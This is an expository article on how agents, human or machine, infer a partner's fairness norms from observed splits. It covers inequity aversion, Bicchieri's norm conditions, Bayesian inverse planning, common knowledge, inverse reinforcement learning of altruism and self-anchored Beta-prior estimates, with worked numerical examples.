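# How learning agents infer a partner's norms: observed fairness, self-anchoring and common knowledge

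## The problem and the concepts it needs

Norms are the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups, such as who pays for dinner, how colleagues share credit, or how two strangers split something they find. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists study how norms arise and why anyone follows them. Part of that work concerns how agents, whether people or machines, infer each other's norms. An agent that has to cooperate with a stranger needs to estimate what the stranger considers fair, usually from little more than a few observed choices and its own sense of fairness.

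Suppose two agents, a divider and an observer, share 10 points in every round. The divider either splits the points equally or keeps 8 and gives the observer 2. The observer has no say in the split, but after a few rounds it must judge what the divider considers fair.

The judgement matters because the two agents may later need each other for a joint task that each would rather leave to its partner. Such a task is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off if everyone does. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes the standard two-player version, the prisoner's dilemma, with four payoffs. A player gets T for defecting against a cooperator, R when both cooperate, P when both defect and S for cooperating with a defector, where T > R > P > S. A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner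 does, yet two defectors each get less than two cooperators. Dividing a fixed 10 points supplies evidence for the later dilemma, but it is not itself a social dilemma because the total never changes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a purely selfish player defects whatever it believes about its partner, but a player who accepts a norm of cooperation has a use for an estimate of the partner's norms. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has argued that such a norm changes how players rank the outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), they now rank mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, exploiting a cooperator third and being exploited last. If these outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, values chosen only for illustration, and the partner cooperates with probability q, then cooperating yields 3q on average and defecting yields q + 2(1 − q). Cooperating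 is therefore better only if q is above one half, and even a willing cooperator should defect against a partner it expects to defect. *Exploit or conform?* (2026), a study of how language models use beliefs about a community, includes a related calculation in which expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma turns upwards once community belief in cooperation reaches 50%. The exact turning point depends on the payoffs.

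The observer sees the divider's splits but not the reasons for them, so it cannot infer the divider's norm from the splits alone. A 5/5 split may come from a dislike of being ahead, from a belief that the observer expects equal shares, or from a wish to look good before the joint task. A norm can also shape behaviour without producing compliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Colin Turnbull's report that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers, hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. Someone who counted shared meals would have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing, even though they hunted alone to evade it.

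Machines also struggle to learn norms by watching others. In *NormGym* (2026), which tests whether models can learn norms through social interaction, the models' beliefs about a norm improved most after they violated it themselves and hardly at all after they watched others comply. One model saw 173 moves by other agents that contradicted its belief, but revised the belief only when it broke the rule itself. This is a weakness in how current models use evidence and does not show that the evidence was uninformative.

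### What a norm is

*Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) restates Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm to exist. People must be aware that a particular rule applies to their situation, and they must prefer to follow it provided that they hold two beliefs. The first is an empirical expectation, that sufficiently many others will follow the rule. The second is a normative expectation, that sufficiently many others believe they ought to follow it. If a group's members meet these conditions and their beliefs are correct, the norm exists and the group follows it.

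A norm is a rule that people follow because they believe that enough others follow it and think that everyone ought to. How many is enough varies from person to person, and a norm can survive a good deal of deviance, particularly when it is new or when nobody thinks it very important.

It is easy to confuse a personal taste for fairness, a belief about what others expect, and a norm that a group shares. A divider who would split evenly even if nobody cared has a taste for fairness. One who would happily take the 8, but believes that the observer thinks it wrong, has a normative expectation. Neither is enough for a norm, which requires a group whose members have accurate normative expectations and prefer to conform because of them.

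People's own attitudes sometimes differ from what they believe about others' attitudes. In 1972, Robyn Dawes reported that landlords who were asked whether they would rent to an unmarried couple all said yes, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. If they meant what they said, they would have predicted each other more accurately by assuming that other landlords shared their own attitude. Empirical and normative expectations can also differ. In a 2009 experiment by Bicchieri and Erte Xiao, people decided how much money to give to a passive recipient after learning what earlier participants had done, what earlier participants said one ought to do, or both. When the two messages conflicted, only the information about what others had done affected choices. An observer can therefore know what its partner approves of without knowing what the partner will do.

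### Fairness as a weight

Normative preference is the weight an agent gives to a standard, such as fair division, relative to its own gain. Models of this weight differ mainly in which standard they use and whether the weight depends on beliefs.

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a model in 1999 in which some people care about equity. Their utility function expresses inequity aversion: it subtracts a penalty for having less than others and another for having more. For two players, where x is the agent's own payoff and y its partner's, the function is

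U(x, y) = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

The weight α measures how much the agent minds being behind, and β, its fairness weight, measures how much it minds being ahead. Only one penalty applies at a time, and neither applies to an even split. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. On this view, people may dislike being ahead, but no more than they dislike being behind. They found β = 1 implausible because an agent who is ahead would then get nothing out of a further point for itself.

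A divider with β = 0.6 values the 8/2 split at 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 and the even split at 5, so it chooses the even split. With β = 0.2, it would value the 8/2 split at 6.8 and choose that instead. An observer with α = 0.8 who receives the 2 points values the uneven split at 2 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8, so it would rather both players got nothing. This is how the model explains why responders often refuse low offers in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests a division and the responder can refuse it and leave both with nothing. A responder who wanted only money would accept those offers.

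Inequity aversion is one of several candidate standards. Some people prefer the largest total even if it is split unequally, and in one set of experiments that Capraro and colleagues review, this kind of preference was consistent with 97% of the data, against 75% for inequity aversion. People also disagree about fairness when they have worked for the money. In another experiment, where payoffs depended on both effort and talent, 39.7% of subjects acted as strict egalitarians, 43.4% wanted to even out differences due to talent but not those due to effort, and 16.8% thought that each person should keep what they had produced. The 10-point case avoids both complications because either split adds up to 10 and nobody has earned the points.

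Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's weights, the norm penalty in Bicchieri's utility function depends on expectations. The function takes the agent's material payoff and subtracts k times the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes to any other norm-following player, where k is the agent's sensitivity to the norm. Suppose the norm is to split evenly. An 8/2 split then gives the observer 3 points less than a 5/5 split, so a divider with k = 2 values the uneven split at 8 − 2 × 3 = 2 and chooses 5/5. But the penalty applies only if the conditions for the norm hold. In the later version that Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe, it drops out when the agent does not believe that the other players will follow some rule. The same divider then values the uneven split at 8 and chooses it, while a Fehr–Schmidt divider with β = 0.6 chooses 5/5 in both situations. A run of even splits could therefore come from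 either divider, because their choices differ only when expectations change.

In an experiment published in 2010, Bicchieri and Alex Chavez varied what responders knew in an ultimatum game. Proposers could offer $5/$5, offer $8/$2 in their own favour, or let a coin decide between the two. Most participants believed that a majority considered both the even split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when everyone knew it was available and responders could see whether it had been used. When responders did not know the coin existed, proposers chose $5/$5 considerably more often than the coin. When responders knew about the coin but could not tell whether it had produced the offer, $8/$2 became the most frequent choice. A fixed preference for equal outcomes cannot explain this pattern by itself. But because responders could reject offers, some of the shift may reflect fear of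 rejection as well as respect for a norm.

### From conduct to preferences

The observer needs a theory of mind to estimate the divider's preferences. Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and preferences to others and to predict their behaviour from them. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether a chimpanzee had one. First-order theory of mind concerns what another agent thinks or wants, as in "the divider wants to split evenly". Second-order theory of mind concerns what that agent believes about someone else's thoughts or wants, as in "the divider thinks that I want to split evenly". According to the review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning*, even people find the higher orders difficult.

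The review describes two ways to work out what someone else has in mind. One is to apply rules or causal and probabilistic reasoning to their behaviour. The other is simulation, which means asking what you would do, think or feel in their situation. Simulation takes little effort and needs no history with the partner, which makes it attractive on first meeting, but your own preferences can distort the result. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), a simulated agent's estimate of its partner's priorities shifted when the experimenters changed the agent's own preferences but not the evidence.

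Inverse planning makes the rule-based strategy precise. The observer sees an action and infers which preferences would have made it sensible, which reverses the ordinary planning problem of choosing the action that best serves known preferences. An 8/2 split is sensible for a divider with β = 0.2 but not for one with β = 0.6, so seeing it should shift the observer's belief towards 0.2. *Theory of Minds* (2019) applies the same approach to behaviour in groups.

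Bayes' rule determines how far the belief should shift. The probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the observer considers two kinds of divider equally likely. Fair-minded dividers choose 5/5 nine times in ten, and self-interested ones three times in ten, perhaps to appear fair. After a single 5/5 split, the probability that the divider is fair-minded is 0.5 × 0.9 divided by (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 0.75. Inverse planning supplies the 0.9 and the 0.3, but the initial 0.5 has to come from another source.

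Much of the research on machine agents uses multi-agent reinforcement learning. In this approach, as Sontuoso (2024) explains in *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms*, several agents act repeatedly in a shared environment. Each agent picks an action, receives a reward and sees the environment move to a new state. By trial and error, it looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that brings it the most reward over time.

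Norms can take hold among such agents without any of them reasoning about fairness. In one model that Sontuoso describes, agents gather berries on a grid, and one type of berry is poisonous but has a delayed effect. Long-term rewards improved when agents were rewarded for punishing those who ate the poisonous berries. They improved further when agents were also rewarded for punishing those who ate one harmless type, apparently because this gave them practice at enforcement. These agents don't need to represent what other agents approve of. Another model is closer to the observer's task because its agents learn to predict whether society would approve or disapprove of a behaviour.

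### Common knowledge

Two agents may both know a fact without either knowing that the other knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late. This fact is mutual knowledge, even if each student thinks that nobody else knows it. If one student then says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If E(A) means that every agent knows A, mutual knowledge requires only E(A), while common knowledge also requires E(E(A)), E(E(E(A))) and every further level.

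The extra levels of knowledge can change what people do. Suppose two diners both have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped their face. At the first ring neither moves. Each can then reason that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy face and wiped at once. At the second ring both wipe their faces. Both already knew that at least one face was messy, but until the announcement neither knew that the other knew it.

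The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), and the economist Robert Aumann independently defined it in 1976. Because a finite mind cannot hold an infinite list of beliefs, Lewis required only that agents have reason to believe each level, and he argued that a few conditions generate all the levels. Everyone must know some public fact, such as an announcement, from which everyone can tell that the others know it too. The conclusion that becomes common knowledge must follow from that fact, and the agents must know that they share standards of reasoning and background information. Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", since nothing guarantees that what people commonly believe is true.

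In the 10-point case, both agents might privately think an even split is the rule. If the divider believes the observer has never heard of the rule, it may take 8 points and expect no offence. The observer, unaware of that belief, may see contempt for a rule the divider in fact accepts. To rule out such misreadings by explicit reasoning, the observer would have to ask what the divider thinks the observer expects, then what the divider thinks the observer thinks about that, and so on indefinitely. If the rule is common knowledge, these questions all have the same answer and the observer can skip them.

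To infer the divider's normative preference, the observer starts with its own as a first estimate, which is called self-anchoring. It then uses Bayes' rule to move that estimate towards the fairness it observes in the divider's choices. It also assumes that the norm is common knowledge, so it can skip the nested reasoning and treat an 8/2 split as evidence about the divider's preferences, without allowing for a misunderstanding about the rule. Each of these pieces has its own literature, but the combination has no settled name. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes a closely related module for language models, which asks a model in separate steps for its own belief about the norm, the belief it attributes to each other agent, and a guess that combines them. In that module, a prompt guides the model in weighing the parts instead of a Bayesian formula.

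## What a partner's choices reveal about its sense of fairness

To use Bayes' rule, the observer needs to know the likelihood, which is the probability that each kind of divider would make the observed choice. The earlier example assumed that fair-minded dividers split evenly nine times in ten and self-interested ones three times in ten. An observer with a model of how preferences lead to choices can calculate these probabilities instead.

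The usual model is the softmax rule, under which an agent usually picks the option it values more but sometimes picks the other. For a divider choosing between 5/5 and 8/2,

P(5/5) = 1 / (1 + exp[(U(8/2) − U(5/5)) / τ]),

where exp is the exponential function and τ, the temperature, measures how erratic the divider is. With τ close to zero, the divider almost always takes the option it prefers. With a very large τ, it might as well toss a coin.

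Suppose τ is 1 and the divider has Fehr and Schmidt's utility function. A divider who is never behind values a split at its own points minus β times its lead. With β = 0.7, it values 8/2 at 8 − 0.7 × 6 = 3.8 and 5/5 at 5, so it picks the even split with probability 0.77. With β = 0.1, it values 8/2 at 7.4 and picks the even split with probability 0.08. A single even split therefore favours the fairer type by about 9 to 1. An 8/2 split favours the less fair type by only about 4 to 1, because the fairer type still chooses it nearly a quarter of the time.

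These ratios depend heavily on the temperature. At τ = 3 the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.31, so an even split favours the fairer type by less than 2 to 1. The more erratic the observer thinks its partner is, the less it should learn from any one choice.

### When an even split carries no information

Now suppose the observer can refuse the split, as in the ultimatum game, and the divider knows the observer will refuse 8/2. Choosing 8/2 then leaves both with nothing, which is worth 0 whatever β is. Both types compare 5 with 0 and pick the even split with probability 0.99. An even split is equally likely from either type, so the observer should not change its belief about the divider's type, even after ten even splits in a row.

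Even an uncertain threat has this effect. If the divider thinks there is a 50% chance of refusal, the value of 8/2 halves, to 1.9 for the fairer type and 3.7 for the self-interested type. The fairer type then picks 5/5 with probability 0.96 and the self-interested type with probability 0.79, so a 5/5 offer favours the fairer type by only 1.2 to 1. An 8/2 offer is still informative, because the self-interested type is about five times as likely to make it.

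This is strategic fairness, in which the divider splits evenly because of what its partner might otherwise do. An agent's fairness rate is the probability that it picks the even split in a given choice. For the divider with β = 0.1, this rate rises from 0.08 to 0.79 to 0.99 as refusal becomes more likely, although the divider's preferences stay the same. Observed fairness, a summary of how evenly the partner's past choices divided the gains, is therefore weak evidence of its sense of fairness. The observer also has to know what the alternatives were and what would have followed from them.

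Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if different values would produce different patterns of data, so that enough data would single out the true value. When refusal is certain, β is not identifiable, so watching the partner for longer does not help.

An agent's own values can be just as hard to separate from the norms it follows. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, examined this with simulated proposers in an ultimatum game over 1,000 points. Each proposer demands a weighted average of what its values recommend and what it takes to be normal. It places the norm halfway between the lowest demand it has seen refused and the highest it has seen accepted. If those are 700 and 500, the norm is 600. A proposer whose values recommend 500 and have a weight of one quarter then demands 575, as does one whose values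 recommend 550 and have a weight of one half. The simulated responders combine values and norms in the same way when deciding what to refuse, so their replies are ambiguous too.

The researchers tuned these agents to 5,950 demands and replies from six experiments with people. The agents' average first demand was 558, close to the human average of 562, but by the tenth round it had risen to 647, compared with 584 for people. A profiling program then searched 19,392 combinations of preferences for those that best matched a proposer's demands. When several matched equally well, the program took the responder's role and gave replies unlike any the proposer had seen. These replies change what the proposer takes to be normal but not what it values, so its next demand helps show how much weight it gives to each. This method and a second one based on counterfactual questions both made the estimates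 more certain, and the second needed fewer interactions.

The model assumes that a proposer who adjusts to refusals is following a norm, but a proposer who only wanted money would also adjust to them, to find the highest demand that responders accept.

### Why the payoffs have to vary

Removing the observer's power to refuse solves only part of the problem. In the 10-point game, every point the divider gains is a point the observer loses. As long as the divider is not behind, one split is worth more to it than another by (1 − 2β) times the extra points it keeps. Its choices therefore depend only on the ratio (1 − 2β)/τ. A divider with β = 0.7 and τ = 1 and a divider with β = 0.9 and τ = 2 both pick 5/5 over 8/2 with probability 0.77. These two dividers would also behave alike if the uneven option were 7/3 or 9/1, or if every payoff were ten times larger.

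The observer can tell the two dividers apart if the options have different totals. Suppose the alternative to 5/5 is 8/4, so the divider gains 3 points and the observer loses only 1. The divider with β = 0.7 now picks the even split with probability 0.45, and the other divider picks it with probability 0.57. The gap is small, so the observer would need many such choices to be confident.

Another ambiguity remains even when the total varies. For a divider who is level or ahead, the utility x − β(x − y) equals (1 − β)x + βy, so a dislike of being ahead is arithmetically identical to altruism that puts weight β on the partner's points and 1 − β on one's own. The two motives lead to different choices only when the partner could end up ahead. Suppose the divider with β = 0.7 chooses between 5/5 and 4/8. An altruist with these weights values 4/8 at 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8 and picks it with probability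 0.86. A divider who dislikes being behind as much as being ahead values it at 4 − 0.7 × 4 = 1.2 and picks it with probability 0.02.

### The Utility Bayesian Model

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis designed their experiments with these ambiguities in mind. They used binary dictator games, in which a chooser picks one of two allocations and the other player has no say. In their main experiment they drew all four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible games. The total payoff varies from game to game, and either player can end up ahead.

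Their Utility Bayesian Model describes a person who watches such choices and predicts the next one. It works in the following steps:

1. The observer starts with a probability distribution over the weights that the chooser might put on its own payoff, on the other player's payoff, on being behind and on being ahead.
2. The observer predicts the chooser's next choice from this distribution.
3. After seeing the choice, the observer uses the softmax rule to work out how likely each combination of weights was to produce it.
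4. It updates the distribution by Bayes' rule and starts the next game from the result.

Because the model keeps a whole distribution, it also represents how sure the observer is. A choice between very different allocations can shift the distribution a lot, but a choice between identical ones doesn't change it.

The researchers first tested a simpler version of the model, in which only the two players' payoffs mattered, on 945 simulated pairs who played 24 rounds each. By the last round, the observers' estimates of altruism correlated with the true values at 0.89. The correlation was between 0.93 and 0.95 for the least erratic third of choosers and between 0.80 and 0.84 for the most erratic third.

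In the first experiment, 83 people watched four programmed characters and predicted their choices. The utilitarian character valued both players' points equally, the selfish one valued only its own, the competitive one wanted more for itself and less for the other player, and the masochistic one wanted less for itself. When an option gave the chooser 4 extra points and the other player 2, the first three characters always took it, so that choice did not distinguish them. When an option gave the chooser 2 extra points and the other player 4, the utilitarian and selfish characters took it and the competitive one turned it down. To tell the utilitarian character from the selfish one, participants needed to see the response to an option that took 2 points from the chooser and gave the other player 4.

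Stanley and colleagues then compared models of how participants made their predictions. They scored each model by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the predictions participants made.

| Model of the person predicting | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Utility Bayesian Model | 5,811 |
| Best model that sorts choosers into a few types | about 8,470 |
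| Starting beliefs that never change | 10,684 |
| Only the most recent choice, with no memory | 12,058 |
| Chance | 13,272 |
| Two types, good and evil, with fixed starting probabilities | 14,640 |

The comparison gives good evidence that people combined earlier beliefs with new observations. The researchers note that it does not show people use Bayes' rule, since other ways of combining the two might fit as well. The evidence against types is also strong, because the researchers searched more than 15,000 ways of dividing choosers into three to six types. However, they fitted starting beliefs to each participant only for the best of these alternatives, and ran this comparison with just two weights, on one's own payoff and on the other player's. It did not test how people learn about a dislike of being ahead.

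That weight entered in the second experiment, in which 73 students took turns choosing and predicting. This arrangement also allowed a test for projection, the habit of attributing one's own preferences to others. The researchers compared 526 utility functions by the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. In simplified notation, the best function for an option that gives the chooser x and the other player y was

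U = V₁(x − x′)^γ₁ + V₂(y − y′)^γ₂ − α · max(y − x, 0)^γ₃ − β · max(x − y, 0)^γ₃,

where x′ and y′ are the payoffs in the other option. V₁ and V₂ are the weights on the two players' payoffs, and α and β have the same roles as in Fehr and Schmidt's function. The exponents allow large amounts to matter more or less than in proportion to their size. Fehr and Schmidt's original function came 292nd, 2,118 BIC points behind, where 10 points usually count as decisive. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers treated each person's beliefs as fixed in this comparison, so it concerns the form of the preferences and not how people update.

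To test how well β can be recovered from choices like these, the researchers simulated 73 choosers with known weights, had each play 60 games, and fitted the winning function to the results. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.83 for the weight on one's own payoff, 0.86 for altruism and 0.71 for α, but only 0.60 for β. At 0.60, true differences between choosers account for only a little over a third of the variation in the estimates. The estimated average for the group had almost no bias. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about a population's fairness with this method, but much doubt remains about any one person even after 60 varied games, and far more after only a few splits of 10 points.

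The right utility function may also differ from person to person. A second function, which values payoffs as gains or losses around the midpoint of 3 points, fitted 37 of the 73 participants better than the first. Still, using the first function for everyone achieved 95.4% of the improvement over chance that came from using the best function for each participant.

With these motives separated, the mean weight was 0.26 on being ahead and 0.02 on being behind, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being ahead no more than being behind. Stanley and colleagues attribute part of the difference to earlier experiments with narrow sets of payoffs and to utility functions that left out altruism. This explanation is plausible given the algebra above, but their own evidence comes from 73 undergraduates who played for points and course credit.

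### When the partner's own goals are unknown

In a dictator game, the observer knows how many points each option gives to each player. Outside the laboratory, the observer often also has to work out what people want. A colleague who takes the dull half of a job may be generous, or may enjoy that kind of work.

Inverse reinforcement learning addresses this problem by starting with behaviour and searching for rewards that would explain it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, applied it to groups of agents who may care about one another. They assumed that agent i in a group of n acts to maximise

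Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) × (the sum of the other agents' r).

Here rᵢ is the agent's intrinsic reward (what it wants for itself), and λᵢ is the weight it puts on the others' average reward. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 weighs the others' average reward equally with its own, and one with a negative λ prefers the others to do badly.

λ does not measure a preference for equal shares, although the paper calls it a fairness level. In the 10-point game, an agent with λ = 1 adds the two shares together, so it values both 8/2 and 5/5 at 10 and has no preference between them. The same two researchers called λ "altruism" in 2026, which is a better name.

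They proposed two ways of inferring r and λ together. The direct method predicts how agents with a candidate set of rewards would behave, then calculates how probable the observed actions would be. It assumes that each agent makes softmax choices given what the others do, a condition game theorists call a quantal response equilibrium. The second method, which they call the policy-oriented reward posterior, first estimates each agent's policy from the actions, then measures how close that policy is to the best response under each candidate set of rewards. Candidates for which the policy is far from the best response receive low probability. This method does not require the agents to follow the softmax rule exactly.

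The 2025 paper tested the second method on a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver tomato soup. The game has 390 states and five actions, and every agent earns a point for each soup it delivers. With 3,072 recorded runs of play between the same two agents, the average error in the estimated fairness level was 1.16, slightly worse than random guessing, which scores 1. Adding a third agent and recording all three pairings reduced the error to 0.46 with the same amount of data. Varying the partners made the estimates more accurate, but they were still rough, with almost half the error of random guessing.

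Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, explained how a change of partner can help distinguish altruism from intrinsic rewards. Suppose one cook keeps passing ingredients to another. The first cook may like passing ingredients, or may want the second to succeed. If the first cook is then paired with someone who cares only about deliveries, an altruist should start helping with deliveries, while a cook who likes passing ingredients should keep doing so. The researchers proved more generally that observing every agent in two different groups determines each agent's level of altruism, λ, exactly and its intrinsic rewards up to a constant, provided the groups lead to sufficiently different situations. One extra agent is enough to form the groups. The proof assumes that the observer knows the agents' equilibrium behaviour exactly,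 which no finite record provides.

To test the methods with limited data, the researchers generated random three-player games with 512 states, drew groups from four agents, and gave every method 200 recorded runs of 1,000 steps. The policy-oriented method had an altruism error of 0.024 when the runs came from several groups and 0.352 when they all came from one, again on a scale where guessing scores 1. The direct method did well in both cases, with an error of 0.040 for several groups and 0.059 for one. One likely reason is that the researchers generated the data with the same softmax behaviour that the direct method assumes. In four-player games, the direct method became less reliable as the amount of data grew.

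A larger cooking game showed that an AI partner can fail to help when an algorithm confuses the two kinds of reward. Three mildly antisocial chefs worked in pairs, and the algorithms had to infer each chef's rewards. The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI partner meant to use the inferred rewards to help the other. With the policy-oriented method and all three pairings, the altruism error was 0.008, and the AI partner behaved almost exactly like one that had the true rewards. With MAMQL, an existing method trained on a single pair, making the AI more altruistic left its partner no better off and sometimes worse off, because the inferred rewards were wrong.

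All the agents in both papers were simulated. The model assumes that agents know what the others want and that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. Someone who meets a new partner can't rely on either assumption, so the model suits acquaintances better than strangers.

### Removing the threat and raising the stakes

In the 10-point case, the observer cannot refuse a split, but the partner may still split the points evenly to win its cooperation in the joint task while giving up little. The same concern applies to the experiment by Stanley and colleagues. The other player could not respond within a round, but participants often met again with the roles reversed, which the researchers acknowledge may have made many choosers more generous.

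An observer can avoid this problem by looking at choices that do little for the chooser's reputation. *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality* (Davis, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a subway rider who offers a seat to a pregnant passenger with one who leaves the seat empty. The rider who offers the seat may want to look helpful, but the one who leaves it empty gets little credit. The paper models similar choices in which one person takes some snacks from a shared supply and another gets whatever remains. The chooser's utility is a weighted sum of their own reward and the reward they expect the other person to get, and the observer infers the weights using the softmax rule and Bayes' rule.

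That expected reward depends on what the chooser knows. Taking the last doughnut is inconsiderate if you know the next person loves doughnuts, but not if you believe they prefer cupcakes. When the chooser knows nothing about the next person's tastes, people still think it considerate to leave one of each. The first version of the model could not explain this, because it gave two doughnuts the same expected value as a doughnut and a cupcake. Davis and colleagues fixed this by making a second item of the same kind worth less than the first. If it is worth half as much, leaving one of each is worth 2 units on average and leaving two of a kind only 1.5. In their experiments, the model's inferences about how much the chooser cared about others closely matched people's judgements, while those of simpler models that left out the chooser's knowledge did not.

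If the observer can't find such choices, it can still learn from a change in the stakes. Suppose a self-interested divider with β = 0.1 expects an even split to earn it goodwill worth 3 points in the joint task. It values 5/5 at 8 and 8/2 at 7.4, so it splits evenly with probability 0.65. A fair-minded divider with β = 0.7 who isn't thinking about the joint task splits evenly with probability 0.77, so the two are hard to tell apart. If the payoffs triple, so that the choice is between 15/15 and 24/6, but the goodwill is still worth 3, the self-interested divider values the even split at 18 and the uneven one at 22.2. Its probability of splitting evenly drops to 0.01, while the fair-minded divider's rises to 0.97.

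The test works only if the value of goodwill stays roughly the same. If the joint task becomes more valuable along with the splits, a self-interested divider has as much reason to look fair as before. The observer would then learn more from how the divider treats someone it does not expect to meet again.

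## Combining observed fairness with one's own norm

Before the first split, the observer has only its own norm from which to estimate the divider's. The more it trusts that norm as a guide, the less each split it sees should change its estimate. The calculation is simplest when the divider chooses between 5/5 and 8/2 every time and the observer cannot refuse the split.

Let θ be the divider's fairness rate in this choice and s the rate the observer would have in the divider's place. Under the softmax rule, an observer with β = 0.73 and τ = 1 has s = 0.8. A Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers between 0 and 1, can represent what the observer believes about θ. If the distribution has mean s and strength κ, its height at θ is proportional to

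θ^(κs − 1) · (1 − θ)^(κ(1 − s) − 1).

Suppose the divider then makes n choices and k of them are fair. For any given θ, the probability of this record is proportional to θ^k · (1 − θ)^(n − k). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the result is another Beta distribution, and its mean is

(κs + k) / (κ + n).

The observer's own norm therefore counts as κ imaginary choices, a share s of them fair, which the observer adds to the n real ones. This is why κ is called the anchor strength. The estimate is also a weighted mean of the observer's own rate s and the observed rate k/n, with weights κ/(κ + n) and n/(κ + n) respectively.

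With s = 0.8 and κ = 4, the observer starts with 3.2 imaginary fair choices and 0.8 unfair ones. If 1 of the divider's first 6 choices is fair, the estimate is 4.2/10, or 0.42. If 10 of 60 are fair, it is 13.2/64, or 0.21. The observed rate is 0.17 in both cases, but the anchor affects the estimate less when the sample is larger. The observer also becomes more certain, with the standard deviation of its belief falling from 0.15 after 6 choices to 0.05 after 60.

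The observer can apply the rule one choice at a time. It moves its estimate towards 1 after a fair choice and towards 0 after an unfair one, covering a fraction 1/(κ + n) of the distance on the nth choice. With κ = 4, this fraction is 1/5 on the first choice, 1/10 on the sixth and 1/64 on the sixtieth.

### Giving self a fixed share

A simpler rule always gives a weight of 0.4 to the observer's own norm and 0.6 to the observed rate. After one fair choice in 6, it gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.42, the same as the Bayesian estimate. After more choices, the two rules give different estimates, as the table shows for a divider who splits evenly one time in six.

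| Choices seen | Fair choices | Bayesian weight on self | Bayesian estimate | Fixed-mix estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 18 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 600 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

A fixed weight w equals the Bayesian weight κ/(κ + n) only when n = κ(1 − w)/w, which is 6 here. It gives the observations too much weight when there are fewer than 6 and too little when there are more. As evidence accumulates, the fixed-weight estimate converges to ws + (1 − w)θ, which is off by w(s − θ), or 0.25 in this example. The estimate cannot fall below 0.32, even for a divider who never splits evenly.

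In the extreme case, w = 1 and the partner's conduct has no effect on the estimate of its preferences. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, built learning agents that work this way, although the agents estimate others' rewards rather than their norms. Each agent learns a model of its own rewards, then applies it to what it sees others do. In the main experiments, every agent gets the same reward for the same event, such as eating an apple, so the method can recover the others' rewards. When agents value events differently, the method estimates only what the observer would have received in the other agent's place, and observing the other agent for longer does not correct the error.

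When people predict others' choices, their own preferences seem to act both as an anchor that fades and as a bias that persists. Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, asked 31 people to learn which snack in each of 20 pairs another participant had chosen. Each pair appeared 30 times, with feedback that was correct 80% of the time. In the model that best explained their answers, a person's own taste set the starting belief, which feedback could override, and also biased each answer, however much feedback had arrived. Unlike in the fixed mix, the belief itself still converges, and taste biases only the noisy process that turns the belief into an answer. By analogy, an observer could be nearly certain that the divider is selfish and still occasionally predict an even split.

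### When the anchor reduces error

A rule that fails after 600 choices may still be useful after 6. The usual way to judge an estimate is by its expected squared error, the average of (estimate − θ)² over all the records that a divider with rate θ might produce. An estimate with weight w on self is off for two reasons. It is always biased towards the observer's own norm, by w(s − θ). It also varies by chance, because the observed rate has variance θ(1 − θ)/n, although the anchor reduces this variance by a factor of (1 − w)². The expected squared error is therefore

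w²(s − θ)² + (1 − w)² · θ(1 − θ)/n.

Without an anchor, the error is simply θ(1 − θ)/n. Comparing the two shows that the anchor helps when

(s − θ)² < ((2 − w)/w) · θ(1 − θ)/n.

With w = 0.4, n = 6 and θ = 1/6, the right-hand side is 4 × 0.023, or 0.093, so the anchor reduces the expected squared error only if the two agents' fairness rates differ by less than about 0.30. In the example they differ by 0.63, and the anchor roughly triples the error, from 0.023 to 0.073. For a divider with θ = 0.6, which is much closer to the observer's own rate, the anchor nearly halves the error, from 0.040 to 0.021.

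For the Bayesian rule, w = κ/(κ + n), and the condition becomes

(s − θ)² < θ(1 − θ) · (1/n + 2/κ).

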